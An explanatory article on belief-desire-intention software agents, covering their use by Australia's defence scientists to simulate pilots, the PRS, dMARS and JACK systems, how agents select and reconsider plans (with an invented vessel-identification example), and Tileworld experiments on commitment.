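# Belief-desire-intention agents in military simulation and uncrewed vehicles

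## Simulated pilots and the belief-desire-intention model

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that keeps explicit records of its beliefs, its goals and the actions it has committed to. It acts by choosing among procedures that people wrote in advance. The idea developed in California in the 1980s, in both philosophy and software. From about 1990, researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO), now the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), used BDI agents to simulate fighter pilots in air combat, and afterwards patrol crews and commanders. Later, a BDI agent flew a small uncrewed aircraft.

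### Why defence analysts simulate pilots

An air force choosing between two fighters can simulate the same engagement many times with each one's radar. *The Potential for Intelligent Software Agents in Defence Simulation* (Lucas and Goss, 1999) lists procurement as one use of such simulation, along with planning the future shape of a force, testing command arrangements, and training, where live exercises are expensive.

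By 1990, DSTO had one simulation model for close combat, in which the opposing aircraft stay within sight of each other, and another for medium-range combat, which happens largely beyond visual range. According to Goss and Murray (1996), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aircraft Systems*, the programs represented each aircraft's aerodynamics and engines, the clutter on its radar and the flight of its missiles, but had no explicit model of the pilot. Goss and Murray thought the lack of tactical depth was the models' weakest point. This mattered because DSTO's own research had found that assessing the situation and cooperating within a team were critical to success in combat.

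One way to fill the gap is to bring in real pilots. A human-in-the-loop simulation has real people in some of the positions, while a constructive simulation uses software for all of them. "Constructive" is one of three categories, along with live and virtual, that sort simulations by how people take part. Loper and Sitterle (2023) trace this scheme to a 1991 paper by General Paul Gorman of the US Army. Analysts often want both human-in-the-loop and constructive simulation. *The use of human-in-the-loop and constructive simulation to support operations research*, by Chandran, Luketić and colleagues, describes how DSTG used the two together to help the Royal Australian Navy develop tactics for a new maritime helicopter.

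Real pilots are credible participants in a simulation, but they are scarce. A realistic study of a strike on ground targets needs many aircraft, and Goss and Murray doubted that their division could ever afford enough pilot stations, so software would have to fly the rest of the formation. Training had the same shortage. In the simulator where the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF) taught its tower controllers, instructors sat in another room and spoke the replies of the simulated pilots. Software that plays military units in a simulation is called computer-generated forces. In *Controlling Reasoning Within Battlefield Simulation Agents*, Baxter and Hepplewhite (1997) of Britain's defence research agency gave reducing the number of human operators as a particular reason for using such software.

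### What was wrong with scripted opponents

The computer-generated forces of the early 1990s followed scripts. In DSTO's air combat models, each tactic was a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ended in a manoeuvre. Analysts drew up the tree with fighter pilots and entered it as input data for a particular scenario. Ten successive yes-or-no tests can lead to up to 1,024 endings, and each additional aircraft requires more tests. Goss and Murray report that the trees became so large that analysts had trouble following or changing them, and that this was worse for engagements between several aircraft, which were of most interest.

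Lucas and Goss complained that existing systems such as ModSAF, a widely used American program for computer-generated forces, were useful but could not easily represent a team. They also objected that trainees soon learned the simulated enemy's small repertoire and practised predicting the simulator instead of practising their skills. *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield*, a paper from an American consortium, adds that ModSAF's units often fell short of the desired behaviour even when human controllers directed them, so a large exercise could need many staff and still be unsatisfactory.

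These critics had a commercial interest in replacing the scripted forces. Lucas worked for the company that made one of the replacements, and the American consortium was building another. Lucas and Goss also present the point about predictable opponents as common experience, without an experiment behind it. But the complaint has persisted. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) still found that simulated aircraft tend to lack realistic behaviour, and that modelling by hand is laborious and loses expert knowledge between development steps. *The training force of the future* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) is more encouraging. It reports that participants in a DSTG experiment on training air battle managers could not tell AI agents from human role players. That is a different test from the one the scripted forces failed,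 because an opponent can pass for human in one session and still become predictable after several.

### The parts of a BDI agent

A simulated fighter pilot might have orders to identify an unknown aircraft. Its *beliefs* are its stored information about the world, such as its own fuel, the unknown aircraft's last reported position, and whether the wingman has answered. This information can be out of date or wrong. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, chose the word "belief" over "knowledge" because the stored data give only the likely state of the environment. In a program, a belief may be a variable or a row in a database.

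A *goal* is a state the agent is trying to bring about, in this case that the unknown aircraft is identified. (The "desire" in the model's name is the philosophers' word for roughly the same thing.) A *plan* is a written procedure for reaching a goal or responding to an event. It specifies what should trigger it, when it can be used, and the steps to carry out. A step may be an action, a message to another agent, a change of belief or a further goal. An agent's plans make up its *plan library*. An *intention* is a plan that the agent has adopted and is carrying out. When something happens, such as the unknown aircraft turning away, the agent searches its library for a plan that fits, using a cycle of matching and selection with its own rules.

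Unlike a script, this design stores the goal separately from the procedure. Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, point out that conventional software runs each subroutine with no record of why it is running it. If the subroutine fails, the program cannot recover unless a programmer foresaw that particular failure. A person who misses a train can look for another route because she remembers where she was going. Similarly, if an unidentified aircraft disappears from the radar and the simulated pilot's plan fails, the agent still has the goal of identifying the aircraft and can try another plan, provided someone has written one into the library.

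This arrangement suited the military. Busetta, Rönnquist and colleagues (1999), in *Light-Weight Intelligent Software Agents in Simulation*, say that the BDI model had proved itself on certain kinds of behaviour, such as trained staff applying standard operating procedures. Aircrew spend much of their careers learning such procedures. Lucas and Goss add that ready-made plans ensure predictable behaviour in critical conditions, although their paper also objects to predictable opponents. These positions can be reconciled, because an analyst comparing radars needs to know why the simulated pilot turned away, while an opposing trainee should be unable to guess that it will. A library with many plans, each tied to its own circumstances, might satisfy both, depending on how much its authors wrote.

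### Bratman's argument for commitment

The Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman argued for adding a third component, the intention, to an agent's beliefs and goals, although an agent with only those two might seem able to work out the best action, take it, and then work out the next. The best-known computational form of his argument is in Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*.

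Their starting point is that thinking takes time. In decision theory, an agent picks the available action with the highest expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their likelihood. Only an agent with unlimited computing power could do this afresh at every instant. The longer a real agent calculates, the more likely it is that the world will change and invalidate the assumptions of the calculation. The planning programs of the day avoided this problem by treating the world as unchanging while they planned.

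Bratman and colleagues answer that a plan, once adopted, saves later thought. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can stop weighing other ways to spend her afternoon and work out how to get there. She can ignore options that would prevent her from going, and arrange other things on the assumption that she will be there. The decision has to be fairly stable, since she would gain nothing from it if she reopened it every five minutes.

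Plans should also be incomplete, because an agent cannot foresee the details of the distant future. It does better to choose a goal first and work out the means later. For example, a person can decide to buy a book before choosing a route to the shop or a card to pay with.

An agent that keeps to its plans will sometimes keep to a wrong one, because it planned on partial information. Bratman and colleagues handle this with two mechanisms. A *compatibility filter* discards any new option that conflicts with what the agent already intends. A *filter override* is a list of conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway and reviews its existing intention. For example, a pilot on the way to identify an unknown aircraft could consider photographing a ship on the return leg, because that does not conflict with the intercept. The filter would discard a request to escort a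 transport somewhere else. Responding to a missile warning would also conflict with the intercept, but a designer would write an override for that sort of event. The pilot would then deliberate between the two courses and might still choose the intercept.

The override list is hard to get right. If it is too sensitive, the agent keeps reconsidering and its commitments save it no time, while an agent whose list is not sensitive enough carries on through events that should have stopped it. Bratman and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may discard an option it would have chosen had it stopped to think. Such losses come with any filter, and whether an agent suffers too many of them depends on its surroundings and on how well its designer guessed which surprises would matter.

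Rao and Georgeff described the same problem in engineering terms. A system that follows decision theory chooses again whenever the world changes, while an ordinary program runs to the end once started. They argued that neither approach would work in air traffic control, their main example, where the wind can shift both while the system computes a landing sequence and while the aircraft are flying it. A system that reconsiders only at significant moments must store its current course of action, and its intentions serve as that store. Rao and Georgeff also reported objections to the model. Classical decision theorists questioned whether an agent needed all three attitudes, and some researchers in sociology and distributed AI questioned whether three were enough.

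Bratman's theory differs from the programs named after it, as Martha Pollack, a co-author of the 1988 paper, stressed in her contribution to the discussion by Georgeff and colleagues. The Procedural Reasoning System, the programming environment from which the Australian work descends, lets a designer build agents that filter their options in the way Bratman describes, but does not require it. The two groups also use the word "plan" differently. Bratman and colleagues use it for what an agent has adopted and call the contents of the library recipes, whereas the programmers call a recipe a plan and an adopted recipe an intention. The programmers' usage is more convenient for describing software.

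### From PRS to dMARS to JACK

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) was developed in the mid-1980s at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky published the ideas behind it in 1986, and *Planning Agents* names PRS as the first implemented BDI architecture. It was written in the programming language Lisp. Its best-known application diagnosed faults on the space shuttle.

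Georgeff moved to Melbourne, where he and Anand Rao worked at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute (AAII). The institute developed the second system, the Distributed Multi-Agent Reasoning System (dMARS), which Busetta and colleagues date to the mid-1990s. It was written in C++ and designed for many agents. Goss and Murray expected the change of language to let dMARS run on a wide range of Unix workstations, and so work with the DSTO division's existing combat models, most of which ran on Silicon Graphics machines.

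The third system, JACK Intelligent Agents, was a commercial product that Agent Oriented Software, a Melbourne company, had released by 1999. Busetta and colleagues, who worked there, describe earlier agent frameworks as large, monolithic laboratory products that were complicated to use and expensive to integrate with other software. They built JACK as an extension of Java. A programmer declares agents, events and plans with a few added keywords, and a compiler turns the result into ordinary Java, so the rest of a simulation can treat each agent as another software object. Many agents can share a single process, which saves computing resources in large scenarios. Each agent has a clock that can follow simulated time, so an analyst can run a scenario quickly up to the critical moment and then step through it. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it shows that the company thought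 its customers already owned large simulators and wanted simulated pilots to plug into them.

Through both changes of system, plans remained procedures prepared in advance, as in PRS. The BDI model did not strictly require this, and Lucas and Goss note that such agents might also plan or learn while running. But learning was a known weakness, and the panel that Georgeff and colleagues took part in opened with the criticism that the basic model seemed unsuited to systems that must adapt their behaviour. Pollack correctly replied that nothing in Bratman's claim about commitment prevented learning, but a learning mechanism would still have to be added.

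### What DSTO set out to do

DSTO's aircraft researchers took up artificial intelligence in 1989, and in 1990 they asked four potential contractors for proposals on modelling a pilot's situational awareness in medium-range combat. Two replied, and DSTO funded both. Swinburne Institute of Technology proposed a psychological model of the pilot's mind that could represent differences between individuals. AAII proposed to represent, select and execute tactics, and DSTO gave this the higher priority because it was more immediately usable. The resulting demonstrator ran on PRS, had a handful of tactics and modelled the aircraft as a simple moving point. Unlike the decision trees, it already kept the tactics separate from the simulation code, let analysts change them without writing conventional source code, and let anyone inspect them while the program ran.

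According to *Simulating Fighter Pilots* (Heinze, Papasimeon and colleagues, 2008), the programme at first aimed to improve simulated fighter pilots. Its scope later widened. Its main products were SWARMM, BattleModel and a pair of maritime patrol simulations. SWARMM, the Smart Whole AiR Mission Model, was an air combat simulation under development with AAII by the mid-1990s. By 1999 DSTO was developing BattleModel to study a planned airborne early warning aircraft. *Interchanging Agents and Humans in Military Simulation* (Heinze, Goss and colleagues, 2002) describes the maritime patrol simulations, one with agents making the tactical decisions and the other with air force crews making them.

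In all of these, the agents' tactics came from people who wrote out, before the simulated mission began, what a pilot or crew should do and when. They could not cover everything, which leaves the question of what such an agent does when the mission departs from what they expected.

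## How an agent chooses a plan

When a mission departs from what the people who wrote its plans expected, a BDI agent still searches its library for a plan that fits. Rao and Georgeff outlined the loop behind this search. D'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues gave the detailed rules in *A Formal Specification of dMARS* (1998), using Z, a notation that describes software in terms of set theory and logic. They wrote the rules down because several systems said to follow PRS differed from it in important ways. Their rules cover an idealised dMARS and leave out implementation details.

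### What a plan contains

D'Inverno and colleagues explain the parts of a plan with the example of making tea. The event that triggers the plan is becoming thirsty. The context condition, which the agent must believe to be true before it can use the plan, is that it has tea-bags. The body has three steps: get boiling water, put a tea-bag in the cup, and add the water. The agent can perform the last two directly. Getting boiling water is a sub-goal, and the tea plan gives no method for it, so the agent has to find another plan when it reaches that step.

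A dMARS plan can trigger when the agent gains or loses a belief, receives a message or acquires a goal. One plan library can therefore hold both reactions to events and ways of pursuing goals. A plan's body is a tree, with an action or a goal on each branch. Where the tree forks, the agent has more than one way to continue. A goal in the body may be to bring something about, or only to find out whether something is true.

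A dMARS plan also has a maintenance condition, which must stay true while the plan runs, and two lists of belief changes. The agent makes the changes on one list if the plan succeeds and those on the other if it fails.

JACK plans have much the same parts, written in a Java-like syntax. Agent Oriented Software's *JACK Intelligent Agents Agent Manual* (2005) describes a method or statement for most of them, and course slides from KTH, a Swedish technical university, show how they fit into one template.

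| Part | dMARS | JACK |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Invocation condition | `#handles event` and `relevant()` |
| Context condition | Context (optional) | `context()` |
| Steps | Body, a tree of actions and goals | `body()`, which mixes Java with agent statements |
| Condition that must stay true | Maintenance condition | `@maintain` statement |
| Tidying up after success | List of belief changes | `pass()` |
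| Tidying up after failure | List of belief changes | `fail()` |

In a JACK plan, the `#handles event` line names the type of event that triggers the plan, and `relevant()` can then test the details that the event carries. For example, a plan for warships could use `relevant()` to reject an event about a fishing boat. The `context()` method checks the agent's beliefs. According to its documentation, the newer agent language JaKtA also builds a plan from a trigger, an optional context and a body.

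### One turn of the cycle

The pseudocode below simplifies the dMARS rules.

```
repeat
    add new observations, messages and goals to the event queue
    if the queue is not empty
        take an event from the queue (usually the first)
        R := plans whose trigger matches the event
        A := plans in R whose context condition holds
        p := select one plan from A
        if the event came from outside
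            start a new intention containing p
        else (the event is a sub-goal of a current intention)
            put p on top of that intention
    else
        choose an intention
        carry out the next step of its top plan
```

R contains the *relevant* plans and A the *applicable* plans. Airiau, in *BDI programming*, writes a plan compactly as a trigger, a context condition and a body. If plan *p* has trigger *t*, context condition ψ and body *b*, this gives

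$$p = (t_p : \psi_p \leftarrow b_p)$$

For a library *L*, an event *e* and the agent's current beliefs *B*, the two sets are

$$\mathrm{Relevant}(e) = \{(p,\sigma) : p \in L,\ \sigma = \mathrm{mgu}(t_p, e)\}$$

$$\mathrm{Applicable}(e,B) = \{(p,\sigma\tau) : (p,\sigma) \in \mathrm{Relevant}(e),\ B \models \psi_p\sigma\tau\}$$

σ and τ are substitutions, which assign values to variables. A trigger usually contains a variable, as in "identify vessel V". If the event is "identify vessel 7", then σ sets V to 7. The mgu, or *most general unifier*, is the least specific substitution that makes the trigger and the event identical. If none exists, the plan is not relevant. The second formula includes a relevant plan only if its context condition follows from the agent's beliefs once τ has assigned values to any remaining variables. The symbol ⊨ means "has as a logical consequence".

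The same plan can enter the applicable set more than once. Suppose a plan's context condition is that another aircraft is nearby, and the agent believes two are. The set then contains two versions of the plan, one for each aircraft, and the agent has to choose between these as well as between different plans.

Rao and Georgeff rejected using a general theorem prover to test whether one statement follows from others, because the time it needs has no fixed limit and an agent that reasons for too long cannot react. They restricted beliefs to plain facts about the present, with no "either... or" and no "if... then", so checking a plan's context condition is close to looking up entries in a table. Such an agent cannot store the belief that a vessel is either a trawler or a patrol boat, although that is often all a human crew would know.

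An intention in dMARS is a stack of plans. If a commander's message triggers a plan, that plan starts a new stack. When the plan reaches a sub-goal, the agent first checks whether its beliefs already satisfy the sub-goal. If they do, the agent moves on to the next step. If not, it suspends the plan, treats the sub-goal as a new event, and puts the plan it chooses on top of the same stack. When the top plan succeeds, the agent removes it and resumes the one underneath. An agent can have several stacks at once, and Rao and Georgeff let it run the stacks in parallel, put them in order, or suspend one until some condition holds.

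In the detailed rules, the agent carries out a step of an intention only when no event is waiting. This gives the designer a reason to limit what counts as an event, because a simulated pilot that treated every radar update as one might spend a busy fight choosing plans and carry out few of them.

### When several plans apply

The dMARS specification gives each agent a function that selects one of the applicable plans, but leaves the selection criteria to the designer.

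The simplest rule is to try plans in the order they were written. JACK divides events into "normal" events and "BDI" events. For a normal event, according to the manual's chapter on events, the agent tests its plans in the order the programmer declared them and takes the first that is both relevant and applicable, without examining the rest. This takes little computation and is easy to predict, but the order of plans in the file then affects the agent's tactics. If a plan with an easily met context condition comes first, the agent may never reach the plans below it. Assigning priorities, which JACK calls precedence, is a little more flexible because an author can rank a plan explicitly, wherever it appears in the file.

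Neither rule depends much on the situation once several plans have passed their tests. For BDI events, JACK also allows meta-level plans, which choose among other plans. When several plans are applicable, the agent can raise a further event called `PlanChoice`. A plan that the programmer has declared as choosing for the original event can then respond, and its body picks one of the candidates. Because a meta-level plan can consult the agent's beliefs, a simulated pilot could prefer a cautious tactic when its wingman is missing and a bolder one otherwise.

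Meta-level plans bring back some of the deliberation that the agent's commitments were supposed to avoid, so plan writers have reason to use them sparingly. They are also written in advance, so they can only take account of considerations that their writers thought of. If two meta-level plans both apply, the agent needs another rule to choose between them, and in practice the choice comes down to something as crude as the order in which they were written.

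### An invented example: identifying a vessel

This example is invented, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. A patrol aircraft receives a message to identify vessel 7 before the vessel reaches a harbour. The aircraft's library has three plans for this goal. Each plan has two sub-goals, and each sub-goal has three plans of its own.

| Plan for "identify the vessel" | First sub-goal and its three plans | Second sub-goal and its three plans |
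|---|---|---|
| Fly past | Reach the vessel: fly direct; go around weather; approach from astern | Read the name: from the left side; from the right side; from a photograph |
| Image from a distance | Reach a point 30 km away: fly direct; go around weather; approach with the sun behind | Obtain an image: daylight camera; infrared camera; imaging radar |
| Hand over to another aircraft | Get agreement: ask the nearest; ask the best equipped; ask the base to assign one | Pass on the vessel's track: by data link; by voice; through the base |

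The library therefore has 3 plans at the top and 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 below them, or 21 in all. If no plan fails, the choices combine into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of pursuing the goal. A diagram of these goals and plans is called a goal-plan tree.

The aircraft believes that it has 105 minutes of fuel, that visibility is 40 km and that the vessel is 150 km away. It flies 6 km a minute, so the vessel is 25 minutes away and the imaging point, 30 km short of it, is 20 minutes away. It also believes that the flight home will take 45 minutes from either place, that it must land with 30 minutes of fuel left, that the vessel is 60 minutes from harbour, and that a second aircraft is 120 km from the vessel.

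The message triggers three of the 21 plans. The other 18 have sub-goals as triggers, so they are not relevant yet. The agent then tests the context conditions of the three triggered plans against its beliefs.

| Plan | Context condition | Test | Applicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly past | Visibility of at least 5 km; fuel for the flight out, a 10-minute pass, the flight home and the reserve | 40 km is enough; 25 + 10 + 45 + 30 = 110 minutes, but the aircraft has 105 | No |
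| Image from a distance | Visibility of at least 30 km; fuel for the flight out, 5 minutes of imaging, the flight home and the reserve | 40 km is enough; 20 + 5 + 45 + 30 = 100 minutes, and the aircraft has 105 | Yes |
| Hand over | Another aircraft within 180 km of the vessel | The second aircraft is 120 km away | Yes |

Two plans are applicable. If the agent considers plans in the order in which they are written, it chooses to image the vessel from a distance, because that plan comes before handing over. A designer might add a meta-level plan that prefers handing over whenever a second unidentified vessel is within 100 km, so that this aircraft is free to investigate the second vessel. Here the agent has no belief about a second vessel, so the meta-level plan would not apply and the agent would still choose by written order.

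In simplified JACK, the chosen plan would look something like this:

```
plan ImageFromDistance extends Plan {
    #handles event IdentifyVessel request;
    #posts event ReachImagingPoint reach;
    #posts event ObtainImage obtain;

    context() { visibility >= 30 && fuel >= fuelNeeded; }

    body() {
        @subtask(reach);
        @subtask(obtain);
    }
}
```

The message came from outside, so the plan starts a new intention. The plan's first step is the sub-goal of reaching the imaging point. The agent does not believe that it is already there, so it treats the sub-goal as an event and finds three relevant plans. It knows of no bad weather on the way, so it chooses the plan to fly direct and puts it on top of the stack.

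After 20 minutes the aircraft arrives, and the agent removes the finished plan and turns to the second sub-goal, obtaining an image. The light has faded by now, so the daylight camera's context condition fails. The conditions for the infrared camera and the imaging radar both hold, and the agent chooses the infrared camera because it comes first in the file. If the agent had chosen a sensor when the message arrived, it would have chosen the daylight camera.

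### What this way of choosing buys

In the example, the agent made three choices and tested at most three context conditions for each. It did not compare whole courses of action or compose any of its own. The agent can choose quickly because people worked out the plans beforehand.

In the air traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe, a simulated aircraft can reach its destination at a given time in many ways, including flying low at full speed. The plans prepared for it contain only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so the agent never has to consider the wasteful ones, but it also cannot fall back on them.

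Speed also depends on programmers keeping the tests quick to compute. Busetta and colleagues explain that a JACK programmer can put ordinary Java inside an agent's components. Nothing in the cycle itself prevents a context condition from starting a long calculation.

The change of sensor shows the benefit of deciding details late. A plan names its sub-goals, and the agent chooses how to achieve each one only when it reaches it, based on what it believes at that moment. This follows Bratman's point that an agent should leave its plans incomplete. But the agent adopts a plan without checking whether it can complete the later steps. It checked the fuel and the visibility before setting off to take an image, but not whether any of its sensors was working. A human crew would probably consider that before turning towards the vessel.

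The third benefit is that the library is easier to maintain. Because each plan's trigger names the goal and no plan needs to mention the others, an analyst could add a fourth way to identify a vessel, such as asking the harbour master, by writing one more plan. Rao and Georgeff say that users can start with plans for a subset of essential situations and add more specific ones as they debug the system, without changing the existing plans. They report that when plans replaced FORTRAN rules for pilot reasoning in an air combat simulation, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. This figure is only a rough indication, since they had helped to develop the technology and give no breakdown. A reduction is believable, though, because the older rules were part of a large conventional program.

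An analyst can add a plan without editing the old ones, but the new plan may change when the agent uses them. For example, if the analyst puts the plan to call the harbour master first and gives it no context condition, the agent will always call and never fly out to look.

### Where the choice goes wrong

Suppose visibility in the example is 15 km instead of 40 km, and the second aircraft has gone home. All three plans are still relevant, but none is applicable. Flying past needs five more minutes of fuel than the aircraft has, taking an image needs clearer air, and there is no other aircraft to hand over to. A human crew might shorten the pass by five minutes or radio a nearby fishing boat. The agent can do neither, because its library has no plan for either action.

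According to the manual's chapter on events, if a normal event has no relevant plan, the task of handling it fails and the agent goes back to waiting for other events. The agent also has nothing to carry out if it has relevant plans but none of their context conditions hold. Designers can keep the agent from failing silently by adding a final plan with no context condition, which reports to the commander that the agent cannot achieve the goal. This works well if the commander is a person. In a constructive simulation the commander is also software, so it needs a plan for receiving the report.

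One of the library's three ways to obtain an image is imaging radar, which can work through haze, but the agent never considered it because the plan above it requires 30 km of visibility. That condition would have made sense when the library had only cameras. If somebody added the radar plan later without changing the existing plans, as the modular design encourages, the agent would not use the radar on hazy days, when it was most useful. A context condition high in the tree is a person's summary of what the plans below it need, and the agent cannot tell when that summary is out of date.

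Context conditions can also leave out a fact that matters. The imaging plan's condition tests fuel and visibility but not how long the vessel will take to reach harbour, although the goal is to identify it before it gets there. This is harmless when the vessel is 60 minutes out, because the plan takes 25 minutes. If the vessel were only 20 minutes out, the agent would still choose the plan, and the vessel would reach harbour before the aircraft had its image. Handing over would be better if the second aircraft were ten minutes away. The agent would have all the facts it needed to work this out, but none of its context conditions would use them.

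An author who spotted the omission could add a test for the time remaining, but it is much harder to be sure that nothing else is missing. The condition for handing over does not test whether the second aircraft carries a camera, and the condition for flying past does not test whether the vessel is in another country's waters. An experienced crew thinks of these questions when they become relevant, but the author of a plan library has to think of them all in advance.

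Even with a complete set of conditions, an agent can choose a bad plan if its beliefs are false, because it tests plans only against those beliefs, *B* in the formula. Suppose a faulty fuel gauge shows 105 minutes of fuel when the aircraft's tanks hold 80. The imaging plan looks applicable and the agent chooses it. The flight out, the imaging and the flight home take 70 minutes, so the aircraft lands with 10 minutes of fuel instead of the required 30. Handing over was applicable throughout and would have used almost none of the aircraft's own fuel, but the agent had no reason to prefer it.

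## How an agent keeps, drops or repairs a plan when the situation changes

An agent's plan may stop suiting the situation, and BDI systems have two separate mechanisms for handling this. In *intention reconsideration*, the agent checks whether an intention it is still carrying out is worth pursuing. In *plan-failure recovery*, the agent looks for another way to reach the goal after a step has gone wrong. For example, a patrol aircraft flying to identify a vessel has to reconsider its intention if it hears of a burning ship, even though nothing is wrong with its present plan. If its camera jams, it has to find another way to identify the vessel.

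dMARS and JACK recover by fairly fixed rules. Reconsideration is harder to automate, and the designers of these systems left much of it to the people who wrote the plans.

### Three degrees of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, defined three strategies that differ in when an agent may give up an intention. They used a logic in which the future branches like a tree. Something is *inevitable* if it holds on every branch and *optional* if it holds on at least one. If φ is what the agent intends, such as "vessel 7 is identified", all three strategies have the same form:

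$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi) \supset \mathrm{inevitable}\,[\,\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)\ \mathrm{U}\ S\,]$$

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", ⊃ means "implies" and U means "until". An agent that intends φ to come about will therefore keep that intention until the stopping condition *S* holds, and the strategies differ only in *S*.

| Strategy | Stopping condition *S* | The agent keeps its intention until |
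|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that it can |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Suppose the vessel sinks before the aircraft arrives. A blindly committed agent keeps searching, because it never comes to believe that it has identified the vessel. A single-minded agent stops once it believes that identification is impossible. An open-minded agent does the same, because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable. It also stops if its goals change, for instance because the commander has lost interest in the vessel.

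An agent can use different strategies for its ends and its means. Rao and Georgeff were particularly interested in agents that are open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. A pilot of this kind would stop trying to identify the vessel if priorities changed, but once it had decided to fly past the vessel, it would not keep reconsidering whether to take an image from a distance instead.

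Rao and Georgeff also proved that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe that it has succeeded. This follows because another of their axioms forbids an agent to hold an intention forever, and a blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has achieved it. That belief may be false. They point out that the proof holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, and that the matching results for the other two commitment strategies depend on conditions the agent cannot control. The definitions help a designer specify the kind of agent they want, but they do not show that the agent will do well.

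The loop that Rao and Georgeff published in 1995 behaves much like a single-minded agent. At the end of each cycle, it drops intentions that the agent has fulfilled or believes impossible. Their air traffic system, OASIS, then on trial at Sydney airport, had a sequencing agent of this kind. Once the agent had worked out a landing order, it kept to it until all the aircraft were down or it stopped believing that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind did not make it recalculate the order if every aircraft could still meet its landing time.

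OASIS could do this because a program can compute whether the next aircraft can arrive on time. Most goals are harder to check. A simulated pilot's beliefs are plain facts about the present, so it will not conclude that a task has become impossible unless someone has written a test for it. Rao and Georgeff's case for limiting reconsideration also assumes that an agent can tell instantly which changes are potentially significant. With a plan library, the library's author makes that judgement before the mission.

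### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

How firmly an agent should commit to a plan depends on how fast the world changes and how long the agent takes to think. Researchers studied this in the Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent scores points by carrying tiles to holes and filling them, while objects appear and disappear. The Tileworld is deliberately artificial so that experimenters can change one feature at a time.

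In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran influential experiments on a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated test environment for agents. They varied γ, the rate at which the world changed relative to the agent's speed. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before thinking again, and a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every opportunity. They measured each agent's *effectiveness*, its score divided by the best score it could have obtained. Bold agents were more effective when the world changed slowly, but cautious agents could be more effective when it changed fast, as long as planning was quick.

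In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a richer Tileworld, where tiles and holes had shapes and the agent had to maintain its fuel supply. She compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, for a total of 7,854 trials. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed seldom considered changes before completing its plan.

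The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change. The gap was modest and widest at the middle rates, but it was statistically significant at all except the slowest and fastest of the eleven rates. Pollack explains that an agent in a slow world gets few new options and has plenty of time to consider them, so it gains little by ignoring them. As the pace rises, the agent loses more by deliberating, but it also loses more by missing opportunities, and past some point the second loss grows to match the first. At the fastest rate both agents failed at nearly everything.

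Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, wanted the agent to set its own level of commitment while running. An ideal agent, in their account, deliberates only when deliberation would change its intentions. It cannot know this without deliberating, so they had it estimate the value of thinking as though thinking were one more action:

$$\text{value of deliberating} = \text{expected gain from a better action} - \text{cost of the time spent}$$

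In their Tileworld, where the agent simply had to reach holes, this reduced to a short rule. The agent goes on towards its chosen hole if

$$\text{distance to the hole} < \frac{\text{average distance to a point on the grid}}{\text{number of new holes expected since it last deliberated}}$$

and otherwise deliberates. If the average distance is 10 steps and the agent expects two new holes, the right-hand side is 5. An agent 3 steps from its hole carries on, and one 8 steps away reconsiders.

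Schut and Wooldridge ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps to compare their adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did best at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one until the rate of change reached about 28, on a scale from 1 to 80, and did worse after that. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's score fell most, because it planned again before every move. The adaptive agent then scored about the same as the bold one. Schut and Wooldridge still consider the adaptive agent better because it made far fewer moves, which the score did not include. Fewer moves would save an aircraft fuel, so the point is reasonable, but the advantage is narrower than their claim to outperform fixed policies suggests.

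Pollack's results are consistent with Schut and Wooldridge's if commitment is chiefly a way to save deliberation time. Pollack's agent used up time when it deliberated, and it gained by committing to its plans. When planning took no time, Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent lost nothing by reconsidering, and it did well in a fast-changing world.

The adaptive agent also had information that a simulated pilot would lack. Schut and Wooldridge told it how fast holes appeared, and they kept that rate constant. They call these assumptions demanding and proposed that later agents should learn the rates for themselves. The agent could also see the whole grid, and its actions always worked. Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons (2001), in *Reasoning about Intentions in Uncertain Domains*, studied worlds where an agent cannot count on this, and Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, in *Intention reconsideration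 in theory and practice*, took up the problem for a mobile robot in a food factory. An air battle is harder still because an enemy pilot, unlike a randomly appearing hole, chooses when to turn and may choose the moment when a committed opponent is least likely to look. More than thirty years after the first Tileworld papers, the philosopher Cariani (2024) still saw an urgent need for theoretical work on when artificial agents should reconsider.

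### What happens when a step fails

Recovery begins when something the agent has tried fails. According to Busetta and colleagues, the JACK kernel, which runs underneath every agent, supplies a default response to failed actions and tasks, and a programmer can override that response.

Under the dMARS rules that d'Inverno and colleagues formalised, an agent recovers in this order:

1. It returns to the last fork in the plan's body and tries another branch from there.
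2. If no branch is left, the plan fails. The agent makes the belief changes on the plan's failure list and removes the plan from the top of its stack.
3. It looks for another plan for the same goal. It tests the context conditions again, against its present beliefs, and leaves out the versions of plans that have already failed.
4. If no plan is left, the goal itself fails. This counts as a failed step in the plan that posted the goal, and the agent begins again at that level.

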